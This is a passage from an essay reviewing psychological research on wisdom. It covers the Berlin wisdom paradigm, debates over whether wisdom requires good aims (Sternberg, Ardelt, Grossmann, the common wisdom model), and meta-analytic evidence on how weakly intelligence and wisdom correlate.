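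Someone who has learned that raters like exceptions could make the opposite mistake and list a dozen without knowing which ones matter. Some of these answers should score low on procedural knowledge, because a list of possibilities isn't a plan for helping the girl.

### Clinical psychologists and people nominated as wise

The group first chose clinical psychologists as likely experts, since they help people with problems like these for a living. Two studies compared them with similarly educated younger and older adults who worked in unrelated fields. The psychologists scored higher, as predicted, but their average was only 3.8 on the 1-to-7 scale, well below the level of a wise answer. Baltes and Staudinger describe this as slightly above the scale's mean value, although the scale's midpoint is 4.

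People who are already good at thinking about such problems may be more likely to become psychologists, which could explain the psychologists' advantage without any effect of clinical work. The group therefore controlled for measures of intelligence and personality. Profession still accounted for 15% of the variation in scores by itself (equivalent to a correlation of about .39), more than any other predictor. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the psychologists could have differed in some way the researchers didn't measure, such as a long-standing interest in other people's troubles.

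Psychologists might also have done well simply because other psychologists, trained to think and talk in the same way, had written the criteria. To check this, the group looked for people whom others considered wise. A panel of nonpsychologists, who didn't use the Berlin definition, chose 21 from a list of 156 people of public distinction. None of the 21 was a psychologist. They were between 41 and 79 years old, with an average age of 64.

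*People nominated as wise* (1995) compares the nominees with clinical psychologists and with highly educated younger and older adults. Participants answered two problems, one about planning a life and one about the suicidal friend. Overall, the nominees did as well as the psychologists. They did best of all on the problem about the friend and were especially strong on value relativism.

This is the best evidence that the Berlin criteria match what other people mean by "wise", since the panel chose the nominees without using those criteria. It is also reassuring that the nominees' advantage appeared on the harder and more serious problem. But 21 people are too few for a precise comparison. Even with as many psychologists as nominees, a difference would have had to be about 0.6 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. The nominees were also public figures, who may be more practiced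 than most people at speaking thoughtfully about difficult subjects.

### Age

Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found no relationship between wisdom scores and age from about 25 to 75. After 75, scores seemed to fall. A separate study of adolescents suggested that most of the growth happens between the ages of about 15 and 25.

Glück, Jäger and colleagues (2024) summarize the later evidence in *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*. They agree that scores rise before 25 and then stay level, but they put the start of the drop at about 60. Declining fluid intelligence partly explains the drop, which makes sense because answering a Berlin problem well requires keeping several considerations in mind.

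These results fit the idea that wisdom is a kind of expertise, since forty more years of life didn't raise the average score. Wisdom scores also differ from fluid intelligence, which starts to decline earlier in adulthood. The results distinguish wisdom less clearly from crystallized intelligence, because vocabulary and general knowledge also decline little for much of adult life.

The averages may also hide people who become wiser with age. Baltes and Staudinger found some evidence that older people were overrepresented in the top 20% of scores when they had also had the right kinds of experience. They guessed that the "world record" for wisdom might belong to someone in their 60s. The studies also compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew older. If the older participants had less schooling, for example, and this lowered their scores,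 people could have been improving with age even though average scores were the same across age groups.

### Talking it over first

The Berlin group thinks wisdom exists partly outside individuals. Baltes and Staudinger call individuals "weak" carriers of wisdom, because most of what a wise person knows comes from other people and the surrounding culture. If this is right, people who have to answer a problem alone may not show all the wisdom they are capable of.

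In *Interactive Minds*, Staudinger and Baltes (1996) tested this by changing what people did before they answered. Some discussed the problem with someone close to them and then had time to think it over. Others imagined a conversation about it with a person of their choice. A third group just had extra time to think alone, and others answered in the usual way.

Both real and imagined conversation helped, as long as people had time to reflect afterwards. The improvement was close to one standard deviation, enough to move an average person above about 84% of those who answered in the usual way. Older adults gained more than younger adults from a real conversation, which was unusual because younger people benefit more from help in most studies of this kind.

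Conversation alone wasn't enough. Staudinger and Joos (2000), in *Interactive Minds*, describe five settings in the experiment, which combined solitary and shared thinking in different proportions. People did best when they talked first and then considered the problem on their own. Staudinger and Joos mention several reasons a discussion might not help, including distraction and incompatible ways of solving problems.

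Imaginary conversations improved participants' answers without giving them any new information. They must have already known much of what they needed to do better, but they didn't use it until they imagined what someone else might say. A low score on the standard test can therefore mean that a person didn't think of something they knew. Stanovich makes a similar distinction between being able to think hypothetically and pausing to do it.

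### Knowing about wisdom and being wise

The sociologist Monika Ardelt argues that the Berlin test measures the wrong thing. Someone could give excellent advice about the 15-year-old girl and still bully their own daughter. Ardelt would say this person knows a lot about wisdom but isn't wise.

Ardelt and the Berlin group disagree partly about where wisdom can exist. Glück explains that Baltes and colleagues see it as a body of knowledge, which books and proverbs can contain and people can learn by watching a wise mentor. Ardelt thinks people become wise only by absorbing insights from difficult experiences in their own lives, and that doing so changes them. In her view, wisdom is a quality of personality, and she measures it with a questionnaire. She agrees that wise people know a lot about life, but she thinks their personality allows them to gain and use this knowledge.

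In one of the Berlin group's studies, Baltes and Alexandra Freund gave adults of different ages a series of life problems and asked them to choose between two proverbs for each. For a problem that required compensating for a loss, the better choice might be "when there is no wind, grab the oars". People chose the fitting proverb more often than the alternative, and older adults were as fast as younger ones, although they are usually much slower on timed tasks. Baltes and Staudinger take this as evidence that people gain wisdom-related knowledge with age. Ardelt could accept the result and still deny that it has much to do with wisdom, because people can know which proverb fits a situation without living by it.

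In *The Two Faces of Wisdom*, Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) defended the Berlin approach in a reply to Ardelt. They say there are several legitimate ways to study wisdom, including working out what ideal knowledge and judgment about life would be, and studying wise people and what they produce. But they add that no person fully matches the ideal: "Wise persons are approximations to wisdom, but they are not wisdom."

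They also reject the charge that their theory reduces wisdom to "cold" cognition, meaning thought without feeling. They say the theory includes emotional, motivational and social factors among the causes, correlates and consequences of wisdom. Some evidence supports this. According to Glück, people with high Berlin scores are more intelligent and creative, but they also have more life experience, are more open to new experiences and are more interested in supporting other people.

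The first part of the reply is a reasonable choice of definition, since we do speak of wise books and wise advice. The second part doesn't fully answer Ardelt. If concern for others is only a correlate of wisdom, someone who has none can still give an answer that scores above 5 on every criterion. Baltes and Staudinger had already seen this difficulty in 2000, when they considered adding a criterion for using wisdom for the good of oneself and others. They had assumed that this motive went along with nearly all of the existing criteria, but admitted that the criteria might not make it explicit enough.

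Whether people who give wise answers also act wisely is an empirical question, and Baltes and Staudinger listed it as open in 2000. Apart from the results for the nominees and the correlations with intelligence and personality, they had no evidence connecting test scores with behavior. They didn't know whether high scorers managed their own lives better than other people, or whether anyone went to them for advice.

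Staudinger later took up part of Ardelt's concern by distinguishing general wisdom, which is about life and other people's problems, from personal wisdom, which is about oneself. According to Glück, Staudinger's view is that some people have plenty of general wisdom but find it very hard to apply to their own problems. The Berlin test measures general wisdom. To measure personal wisdom, Staudinger and Charlotte Mickler developed an interview in which people describe what they are like as a friend, including their strengths and weaknesses, how they deal with difficulties in friendships and why they behave as they do. Raters score the answers on five criteria that roughly parallel the Berlin ones. For example, self-knowledge replaces factual knowledge about life.

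This interview comes closer to what Ardelt wants, but raters still score what people say about their behavior, not the behavior itself. Glück and colleagues describe a newer model that could explain why the two might differ. In this model, people can use their knowledge in a difficult situation only if they stay in a wise state of mind, which depends on their concern for others, their openness to exploring the problem and their control over their emotions. Someone discussing an imaginary girl with a researcher has little reason to become angry or frightened, but might lose access to much of that knowledge in an argument with their own daughter.

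## Does being wise require having good goals?

To succeed, a fraudster who befriends recently widowed people and persuades them to hand over their savings has to know how grief affects people, listen patiently, see things from the victim's point of view and plan for what might go wrong. The Berlin group proposed that wisdom is expert knowledge and judgment about life. By that definition, the fraudster might have a lot of wisdom, though most of us would call them cunning instead.

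Theories of wisdom disagree about whether the fraudster is wise because they disagree about whether wisdom requires good aims. This affects how we should interpret any gap between intelligence and wisdom, since a theory that requires good aims classes intelligent people with bad aims as unwise before anyone collects data.

### Sternberg's balance theory

Sternberg's balance theory, published in 1998, makes good aims part of the definition of wisdom. It defines wisdom as applying tacit knowledge, in line with one's values, to achieve a common good. Tacit knowledge is what people need to know but nobody teaches them directly, such as how a company really works as opposed to how it claims to work.

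A wise person balances their own interests (intrapersonal), other people's (interpersonal) and those of something larger, such as a town, a country or the environment (extrapersonal). They can then adapt to their circumstances, try to change them (shaping), or leave for new ones (selection). In a later version, Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin (*Teaching for wisdom*, 2007) add that wisdom draws on intelligence and creativity, and balances the short term against the long term.

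Suppose a city hospital offers Ana, the only doctor in a small town, a job with better pay and shorter hours. She is exhausted, and her partner would like to move. But her father lives nearby and needs her help, her patients would have to travel an hour to see another doctor, and the town might never find a replacement. If she stays, nearly everyone except her and her partner will be better off in the short term, but she will probably burn out eventually, and the town will lose her anyway.

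Ana could adapt by staying and seeing fewer patients, or select a new environment by taking the city job. She could also try to shape her current environment. She knows from years of dealing with the regional health board that it will pay for a second doctor only if a neighboring town shares the cost. So she persuades the two towns to apply together, and honestly tells the board that she will leave in a year if nobody comes. The plan would benefit some people more than others, but Sternberg and his coauthors accept that a common good may do that.

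In another version of Ana's case, only her aim is different. She doesn't intend to leave, and she uses what she knows about the board to get her pay doubled, expecting the board to find the money by closing the neighboring town's clinic. She has still considered everyone's interests and correctly predicted what they will do. But Sternberg and colleagues write that when someone wants to maximize certain people's interests and minimize other people's, "wisdom is not involved". The fraudster isn't wise either, for the same reason.

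The theory has no rule for how much each interest should count, so another doctor could go through the same steps, choose differently, and also say that she had found a balance. She might decide that her father came first, and turn down both the city job and the extra work of recruiting.

According to this theory, good intentions aren't enough for wisdom. In a symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari (2026), Sternberg recalls advising one of his first graduate students to take the most prestigious job on offer instead of the one that fitted best. The student took it and didn't fit in. Sternberg had meant well but hadn't realized how much he didn't know.

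### Why intelligent people do foolish things

Sternberg thinks leaders who fail are usually intelligent enough. *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, on his website, attributes their failure to a lack of wisdom, which appears as six fallacies. The 2007 article illustrates them with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud.

| Fallacy | What the person thinks | What Enron's top managers did |
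|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic optimism | I'm so smart that whatever I do will work out | Hid losses in shell companies and expected all to be well |
| Egocentrism | What matters is how this benefits me | Enriched themselves at the expense of shareholders, employees and customers |
| Omniscience | I know everything I need to know | Failed to learn from their mistakes |
| Omnipotence | I can do whatever I want | Committed accounting fraud, knowing it was illegal |
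| Invulnerability | I'll get away with it | Traded on inside information and misled the public |
| Ethical disengagement | Ethics is for other people | Ignored ethical principles in running the business |

Sternberg and his coauthors argue that smart people are especially at risk of foolishness because they think they are immune to it. Enron illustrates this, but to test it we would need to know how common the fallacies are among less intelligent people with the same power and opportunities to steal. Research on the bias blind spot supports only the weaker claim that intelligence doesn't stop people from thinking they are less biased than others.

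The article also points out that IQ scores rose by about 9 points per generation in more than a dozen countries, while the 1990s had more genocides and massacres than any period since the Second World War. This comparison is weak evidence about individuals, because wars depend on governments, weapons and much else, and nobody measured people's wisdom over the same years.

Four of Sternberg's six fallacies are mistaken beliefs that even a completely selfish person would be better off without. The other two, egocentrism and ethical disengagement, needn't involve any mistake about the facts. A careful fraudster who knew the risks, stole only when the odds were good and never got caught would show only these two. Sternberg can call that person foolish only because he defines wisdom to include concern for others.

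### Ardelt's three dimensions

Ardelt, who criticized the Berlin group for testing what people know about wisdom, also includes good aims in her definition. Her model has three dimensions, which match the ones she reports from Clayton and Birren's study of the word "wise". The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life and other people deeply. The reflective dimension is a willingness to see things from many perspectives, which makes people less self-centered and better at seeing their own motives. The compassionate dimension is sympathy and love for others, without indifference or hostility.

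Her questionnaire, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, has 39 items. Glück and Weststrate (2022) quote a few of them in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*. People score higher if they agree with "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone," and lower if they agree with "Ignorance is bliss" or that things often go wrong through no fault of one's own.

The fraudster has no compassion for the victims, so isn't wise according to Ardelt's theory. The questionnaire is less strict. If a researcher scores each dimension from 1 to 5 and averages the scores, someone with 5 on the cognitive dimension, 5 on the reflective and 2 on compassion gets a 4, the same as someone with 4 on all three.

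Uneven scores like these are probably common. Glück and Weststrate cite a correlation of only .30 between the cognitive and compassionate dimensions. If the scores are normally distributed, about 40% of people in the upper half on the cognitive dimension would be in the lower half on the compassionate dimension.

The fraudster could also lie, or sincerely believe they are a warm person. Wise people may underrate themselves, since someone who reflects a lot is more likely to notice their own faults. In the 2026 symposium, Sternberg suggests that a low score on a wisdom questionnaire might be as good a sign of wisdom as a high one.

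### Grossmann's wise reasoning

The psychologist Igor Grossmann measures how people reason about conflicts, regardless of what they want to happen. In his research, wise reasoning has four features: recognizing the limits of one's knowledge (intellectual humility), considering other people's perspectives, looking for ways to integrate them, and recognizing that the situation is uncertain and may change. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, call such qualities key cognitive elements of wisdom, a description that allows for other, non-cognitive elements.

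In one of his methods, participants read about a personal or political conflict and say how it might unfold and why. Raters score the answers. Suppose two sisters have inherited their mother's house, and one wants to sell it while the other wants to keep it. Someone who says that the older sister is greedy and will get her way would score low. Someone might score higher by saying that each sister may know something the other doesn't, such as a debt or a promise to their mother. They might add that the sisters may feel differently in a year and could rent the house out until then.

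The fraudster could give the better answer too, because tricking the sisters into selling cheaply would require understanding what each of them wanted and how their feelings might change. Looking for a solution that suits both sisters comes closest to a moral requirement, but people can describe a fair solution without wanting it.

Grossmann and colleagues also developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, on which people recall a recent conflict and answer 21 questions about how they dealt with it, such as whether they put themselves in the other person's shoes and whether they double-checked if the other person might be right. The fraudster could truthfully answer yes to the first of these. In one study that Glück and Weststrate cite, scores on this scale correlated at .24 with being oriented toward other people's needs in relationships, so wise reasoners were only slightly more likely than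 others to have this orientation.

People's reasoning also changes a lot between situations. Americans reason more wisely about US politics when they imagine how it looks to someone from Iceland. *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* notes that people tend to reason more wisely about social problems than about personal ones, although they know more about the personal ones. Imagining being an Icelander for a few minutes probably doesn't make anyone kinder, so these results are a reason to treat wise reasoning and good aims as separate. But aims may also change with the situation, since people often care more about winning when the quarrel is their own.

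### The common wisdom model and its critics

Grossmann also helped write a definition of wisdom that does include morality. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle their disputes about how to define wisdom. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) presents the resulting common wisdom model, along with a survey of researchers' views. In *The Science of Wisdom*, Grossmann summarizes the model as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing".

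The excellence is in metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Wise people know the limits of their knowledge, consider and balance several perspectives, and adapt to the context. The moral grounding consists of three aspirations, all of which the fraudster lacks: balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth, and caring about humanity in general.

The same journal issue carried nine critical commentaries. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, identify two main complaints: that the model neglects emotion and that its account of morality is vague.

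Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, agrees that moral grounding is central to wisdom but doubts that the features most researchers agree on add up to the whole of it. She says she could probably give a high-scoring answer to a test problem, yet in family arguments and useless meetings she sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. Good values and good reasoning don't guarantee that someone can stay calm enough to use them, so she considers the common model a model of wise reasoning rather than wise behavior.

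Kristjánsson and colleagues are more concerned with the vagueness. Suppose a friend asks you to keep quiet about a mistake that will cost their employer money. You value both honesty and loyalty, and a general commitment to truth and shared humanity doesn't tell you how to act. Kristjánsson and colleagues recommend Aristotle's phronesis, or practical wisdom, which includes judging between virtues when they conflict. Aristotle distinguished it from *deinotes*, the cleverness that helps people reach whatever goals they have, which the fraudster has without phronesis. Grossmann himself has called the moral part of the common model "underspecified".

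Other critics wanted to add to the model. Sternberg (2020), in *The Missing Links*, called it useful and largely consistent with his own theory, but said it lacked four crucial elements. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, wanted it to cover how people work out what others think and feel. Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020), in *Only Half the Story*, said it described only practical wisdom and left out *sophia*, the more theoretical kind. The original team responded in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020) and tried to clarify what morality means in the model.

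None of these objections is a claim that a wicked person could be wise. An earlier survey of 30 wisdom experts, which Glück describes, also found strong support for including ethics. On a scale from 1 to 9, the experts rated the importance to wisdom of a sense of justice or fairness at 8.4 and ethical conduct at 8.2. They rated recognizing the limits of one's knowledge highest, at 8.8, and altruism between 7 and 8.

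But Grossmann has since coauthored a paper whose account of wisdom doesn't mention good aims. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems too messy to solve by calculation. These include rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and metacognitive strategies for choosing between them and checking the results. One of the paper's examples of a wise person is Ron, a political consultant who imagines his candidate losing and works out what might have caused it. On this account, Ron would be just as wise if his candidate were a tyrant.

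Johnson and colleagues list as an open question whether people could turn wise AI to malicious ends. If wisdom required good aims, a system that pursued malicious ends wouldn't be wise. They suspect that good metacognition tends to bring good aims with it, and they cite evidence that people with good metacognition are more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. On their definition of wisdom, their suspicion could turn out to be false.

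### The integrative model

Glück and Weststrate try to combine the theories about thinking with the theories about character. They compare wisdom researchers to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. To decide what belongs in their model, they compared it with ordinary people's ideas of wisdom, experts' theories and data. They also used thought experiments, and concluded that we wouldn't call someone wise who knew a great deal about life but cared little about others, or who cared a great deal but knew little. Their model therefore includes both knowledge and concern for others.

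In the resulting model, people can use their knowledge in a difficult situation only if they stay open, caring and calm. In that state, they can also question their own motives and look for a solution that balances everyone's needs.

Concern for others therefore affects how much good a person's knowledge does. Glück and Weststrate don't give a formula, but multiplication is a simple way to picture the idea. Suppose someone scores 0.9 out of 1 for knowledge and 0.1 for concern. The average is 0.5, but the product is only 0.09, because a high score for knowledge does little to offset a low score for concern when the two are multiplied.

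More concern for others isn't always better, though. Glück and Weststrate cite a study in which participants watched videos of people giving advice and judged the advisers wisest when they showed moderate empathy. An adviser who fully shares one person's distress may overlook everyone else involved.

The model rules out the fraudster in two ways. It defines wise behavior as aiming at the common good, and it predicts that people who don't care about others will make worse use of what they know. The prediction could be wrong, because the fraudster may be very calm and curious, and may use their knowledge of grief to great effect. To test it fairly, researchers would have to judge how well people handled a problem without giving them credit for being kind.

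Glück and Weststrate support their view that the theories belong together with a study in which people took four wisdom tests and talked about a serious conflict and another difficult event in their lives. Scores on the four tests mostly correlated below .30. But when raters scored the interviews using the criteria of four theories, their ratings correlated at .70 to .80.

This suggests that the theories have more in common than the tests do. But all four sets of ratings came from the same interviews, so a thoughtful, well-told story could raise them all. Participants also chose which events to talk about, and few people would choose one in which they had cheated somebody.

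### Could bad goals be a kind of ignorance?

Sternberg and colleagues developed three quite different theories of wisdom, but by 2026 they agreed on some points, including that wisdom is oriented toward a common or greater good. Each of them still defines wisdom in their own way.

Sternberg's current "tree-of-philosophy" theory has seven branches, including knowledge, ethics, logic and beauty. He puts more weight on action than before, so someone who works out the right thing to do and then doesn't do it isn't wise. He also says that good ends don't justify bad means, so a fraudster who stole from widows to pay for a children's hospital would not be wise. He separates wisdom from critical thinking because people can analyze a problem well without aiming at any common good.

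Glück defines wisdom as the qualities people need to deal with problems in which interests conflict, emotions run high and no solution is clearly best. One of the six qualities she lists is a greater-good orientation.

Michel Ferrari, a psychologist who studies wisdom across cultures, thinks that calling something wise marks it as worthy of admiration. What people admire depends partly on their values. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tricks the men who have taken over his house, then kills them and the servants who slept with them. Ferrari thinks killing the servants was unwise, but says that many ancient Greeks probably wouldn't have thought so. On this view, we don't consider the fraudster wise, but a society that admired successful trickery might.

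Ferrari and Glück also disagree about where good aims come from. Glück thinks the motivation to work for a greater good may be the hardest part of wisdom to teach adults. Ferrari thinks people can come to understand that helping others benefits them directly, which the Dalai Lama calls "wise self-interest". His example is people without children who don't want to pay for public schools. They forget that they will deal with the schools' former pupils every day, and that their own lives will be worse if those people are badly educated.

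If Ferrari is right, bad aims are often a sign of poor understanding, and a person who understood enough would tend to become good. This argument is convincing for selfish people who depend on those around them. It is less convincing for someone rich enough to live among well-educated people wherever they go, or for harm to strangers and future generations who can't do anything in return. The fraudster could understand perfectly how people depend on one another and still escape the consequences by moving to a new town.

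### Meaning or discovery?

| Account of wisdom | Good aims | The fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin model | Assumed, but not a scoring criterion | Could score high |
| Balance theory | The purpose of wisdom | Not wise |
| Three-dimensional model | One of three dimensions | Not wise, but could get a fairly high average |
| Wise reasoning | Not among the four features | Could score high |
| Common wisdom model | The moral grounding | Not wise |
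| Strategies for messy problems (Johnson and colleagues) | Not required | Could be wise |
| Integrative model | Concern for others is a component | Not wise |
| Ferrari's view | Whatever the judge admires | Depends on who is judging |

Heroism is a useful comparison. If a hero is someone who shows courage in a good cause, then a brave bank robber isn't a hero, and we don't need a study to know that courage isn't enough. But we do need data to find out how often brave people take up good causes.

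The same is true of intelligence and wisdom. If wisdom includes good aims, a brilliant person with bad aims is unwise by definition, but researchers still have to find out how many brilliant people have bad aims. If wisdom is only knowledge or a style of reasoning, researchers have to measure the whole gap between it and intelligence.

The choice of definition can change a correlation without any change in the people. Suppose that intelligence correlates at .60 with wise reasoning, and that concern for others is unrelated to either. A researcher who counts only reasoning as wisdom will report a correlation of .60 with intelligence. A researcher who gives reasoning and concern equal weight will report:

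.60 ÷ √2 ≈ .42

By the normal-distribution formula, the share of people in the upper half on intelligence who are in the lower half on wisdom rises from about 30% to 36%. The increase occurs because the more intelligent people are no kinder than the rest, which is evidence about their wisdom only if wisdom is defined to include kindness.

There is a good case for making good aims part of the definition of wisdom. We use the word "wise" to identify people whose advice we can trust, and a shrewd adviser who wants our money is worse than a dull one who doesn't. In the studies of ordinary language, people's idea of wisdom included fairness and concern for others as well as reasoning. It is also hard to distinguish wisdom from practical intelligence without mentioning good aims. The balance theory separates the two mainly by the common good, so a psychologist who dropped that part might just be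 renaming practical intelligence.

The way people ordinarily use the word "wise" doesn't quite settle the question, because researchers have mostly asked about ideal people or respectable ones, such as teachers and doctors. Glück suggests giving people two versions of a story in which someone handles a difficult situation in the same way, but out of compassion in one and cold calculation in the other. If people called the person equally wise in both, the case for including good aims in the definition of wisdom would be weaker.

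The best reason to leave good aims out of the definition of wisdom is that we can then test whether wisdom leads to them. If a test gives credit for compassion, its high scorers will be more compassionate partly because of how it is scored. The Berlin criteria don't give this credit, so their results are more informative. Glück and Weststrate report that Berlin scores were uncorrelated with a questionnaire on empathic concern (−.01) but moderately correlated with concern for future generations (.34, between latent variables). People who know a lot about life may therefore care more about future generations without having more empathic concern, a difference that a test mixing knowledge with kindness would have hidden.

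Leaving good aims out of the definition of wisdom also means psychologists don't have to decide which aims are good. Glück recalls in the symposium that Paul Baltes insisted that whether some values are better than others is a question for ethics. She thinks psychology may no longer be able to avoid the question, but her own examples show how hard it is to answer. During the COVID pandemic, governments had to decide whom to protect and what to give up to do so, and people who all wanted the greater good disagreed about what it was. She also says that trying to teach someone like the current US president to care about all of humanity seems futile, but the president's supporters are unlikely to accept that as a psychological finding.

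Glück admits that psychologists' preference for liberal and tolerant views may have influenced their theories of wisdom, much as secular researchers wrote questions about open-mindedness that put religious people at a disadvantage. But she cites a study in which even intolerant people imagined a wise person as more tolerant than themselves.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by scoring reasoning and concern for others separately and reporting how each relates to intelligence. People who disagree about whether the fraudster is wise could then accept the same results.

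## How closely do intelligence and wisdom go together?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared wisdom scores with intelligence scores and found mostly weak correlations. In 1997, Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Paul Baltes of the Berlin group gave 125 adults three dilemmas from the Berlin wisdom test, along with 33 scales for intelligence, personality and qualities that fall between the two. They wanted to know how much of the variation in wisdom scores each group of scales could explain, and how much would remain unexplained.

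Variation like this is hard to divide among predictors that overlap. Suppose wisdom correlates at .30 with vocabulary and at .30 with openness to new ideas, and those two correlate at .30 with each other because curious people read more. Vocabulary by itself accounts for 9% of the variation in wisdom (.30 squared). But nearly half of that 9% overlaps with openness, so a researcher who allows for openness first will attribute only about 5% to vocabulary. A small share for intelligence can therefore mean that intelligence has little to do with wisdom, or that the variation it shares with another predictor was attributed to that predictor.

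Simple correlations don't have this problem, and researchers can average them across studies. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) averaged 56 correlations between intelligence and wisdom from 17 samples and found a mean of .12. If that were the true correlation, about 46% of people in the upper half on intelligence would be in the lower half on wisdom, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The equivalent figure for rationality was 32%, based on the latent-variable correlation of .54.

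Averages like this can mislead if journals prefer to publish certain results. But about 41% of these correlations came from unpublished work, and these had the same average as the published ones.

### Which test, and which kind of intelligence?

The 56 correlations varied far more than chance would produce, and the kind of wisdom test explains some of the variation. Performance measures, in which raters score people's answers, correlated .15 with intelligence on average. Self-report measures averaged .03, which was not significantly different from zero.

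Dong and colleagues had predicted this. Interviewers press people to think hard about a dilemma, so a performance measure records something close to their best effort, as an IQ test does. On questionnaires, people describe what they are usually like, and the items often cover feelings and motives that have little to do with solving problems. Stanovich used the same distinction between best and ordinary effort to explain why IQ predicts some errors of judgment poorly.

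The results for individual tests don't fit this explanation very well, though. Of the questionnaires in the table, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale covers humor, openness, managing emotions, reflecting on the past and coping with difficult experiences. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory covers things like peace of mind and a sense of connection with the world.

| Wisdom measure | Type | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
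|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | Performance | .22 | .17 to .28 |
| Interview about oneself as a friend (Staudinger and Mickler) | Performance | .08 | −.03 to .19 |
| Wise reasoning about a described conflict (Grossmann) | Performance | .05 | −.01 to .11 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | Self-report | .09 | −.01 to .19 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | Self-report | .08 | −.02 to .19 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | Self-report | −.01 | −.12 to .10 |
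| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Self-report | −.10 | −.26 to .06 |

Only the Berlin test's correlation with intelligence is clearly above zero. In Grossmann's task, people also discuss a difficult problem in their own words and raters score their answers, but the correlation is almost certainly lower. So effort and verbal skill can't fully explain the Berlin test's correlation.

The two tests also differ in that the Berlin raters give credit for knowledge about life, while Grossmann's raters look for things like considering other people's perspectives and expecting the situation to change. Intelligence may predict that knowledge much better than it predicts these habits of reasoning. Dong and colleagues similarly say there is no obvious reason why intelligence should go with recognizing uncertainty, taking other people's perspectives or caring about them. But different people took the two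 tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The relationship also depends on the kind of intelligence. Across all the tests, wisdom correlated at .21 with crystallized intelligence, which rests on acquired knowledge, but at only .07 with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems. This difference isn't surprising, since people who know a lot of words have often learned a lot about life from the same books and conversations.

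Some of the overlap may arise because the intelligence and wisdom tests ask similar questions. Dong and colleagues included among their tests of crystallized intelligence questionnaires on practical knowledge and the comprehension part of the Wechsler IQ test, which asks people to explain everyday social rules. Being able to explain why people should keep promises, for example, also helps in answering a Berlin dilemma.

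The .03 correlation between general intelligence and wisdom looks odd, because general tests mix fluid and crystallized questions and so it should fall between .07 and .21. A possible reason for the low figure is that researchers who used general tests also tended to use different wisdom measures. Dong and colleagues examined the type of wisdom test and the type of intelligence test one at a time, so they couldn't separate the two influences. The .21 for crystallized intelligence may partly reflect how often researchers paired vocabulary tests with the Berlin dilemmas.

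Random noise in the scores doesn't explain why the correlations are so low. Dong and colleagues averaged the correlations as reported, without correcting them for unreliability. The lowest reliability that the Berlin group reported for people who took the test twice was .65. If the intelligence test had a reliability of .85, Spearman's formula gives:

.22 ÷ √(.65 × .85) ≈ .30

This relationship is stronger than .22, but still weak enough for many intelligent people not to be wise. The correction hardly changes the correlation for self-report measures, because it multiplies a number close to zero.

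### Could intelligence be necessary for wisdom?

Intelligence could be necessary for wisdom even if the two are only weakly correlated, because highly intelligent people could still be anything from very foolish to very wise. Necessary condition analysis, a method developed by Jan Dul, tests for this directly. The researcher plots wisdom against intelligence and checks whether the upper left corner, where people with low intelligence and high wisdom would appear, is empty. The researcher then draws a ceiling line along the top edge of the points. The effect size, which runs from 0 to 1, is the empty area above this line as a share of the rectangle between the lowest and highest scores on each test. A computer then shuffles the wisdom scores among the participants many times to see how often chance leaves an empty area at least as large.

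Suppose IQ scores in a study run from 80 to 130 and wisdom scores from 1 to 5. Nobody with an IQ of 80 scores above 3 for wisdom, and from there the ceiling rises in a straight line until it reaches 5 at an IQ of 114. The empty corner is a triangle 34 points wide and 2 points high, and the whole rectangle is 50 by 4:

(½ × 34 × 2) ÷ (50 × 4) = .17

Under this ceiling, a wisdom score of 4 requires an IQ of at least 97. But if people were spread evenly below it, the correlation between intelligence and wisdom would be only about .28. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that intelligence accounts for about 8% of the variation in wisdom, and would miss the ceiling.

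Dong and Fournier (2022) applied this method to 298 people. They found that intelligence had an effect size of about .16 to .18 on wisdom measured by performance, close to the one in the example, but no significant effect on self-reported wisdom.

The effect size from necessary condition analysis reflects something that a correlation doesn't. *Looking Beyond Linear* compares the two statistics for wisdom and well-being. Well-being was much more closely correlated with self-reported wisdom than with wisdom scored from open-ended answers, but the effect sizes were about the same for both.

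It isn't always clear what it measures, though, because the ceiling depends on a few people at the edge of the graph. In the example above, adding one participant with an IQ of 85 and a wisdom score of 5 would reduce the effect size from .17 to .05 or less. That person might be a real exception, or might have scored low on the IQ test after sleeping badly.

The corner could also be empty even if intelligence isn't necessary for wisdom. Suppose the two just have a correlation of .22 and scores follow the normal distribution. In a sample of 298, we should then expect only about 0.5 people to be at least 1.5 standard deviations below average in intelligence and at least 1.5 above average in wisdom, so the corner will be empty more often than not.

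Shuffling the scores doesn't solve this, because it removes the ordinary correlation along with any necessary relationship. With shuffled scores, the expected number of people in that corner rises to about 1.3. An unusually large empty area is therefore good evidence that intelligence and wisdom are related, but weaker evidence that one is necessary for the other.

Larger samples would help show whether intelligence is necessary for wisdom or only correlated with it. Among 10,000 people, an ordinary correlation of .22 would produce about 16 with low intelligence and high wisdom, while a strict necessary condition would produce none. Researchers can also compare this group with people who have high intelligence and low wisdom. An ordinary correlation would make the two groups equally small, but if intelligence is necessary and not sufficient, the second group should be much larger.

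### Different ages, different kinds of intelligence

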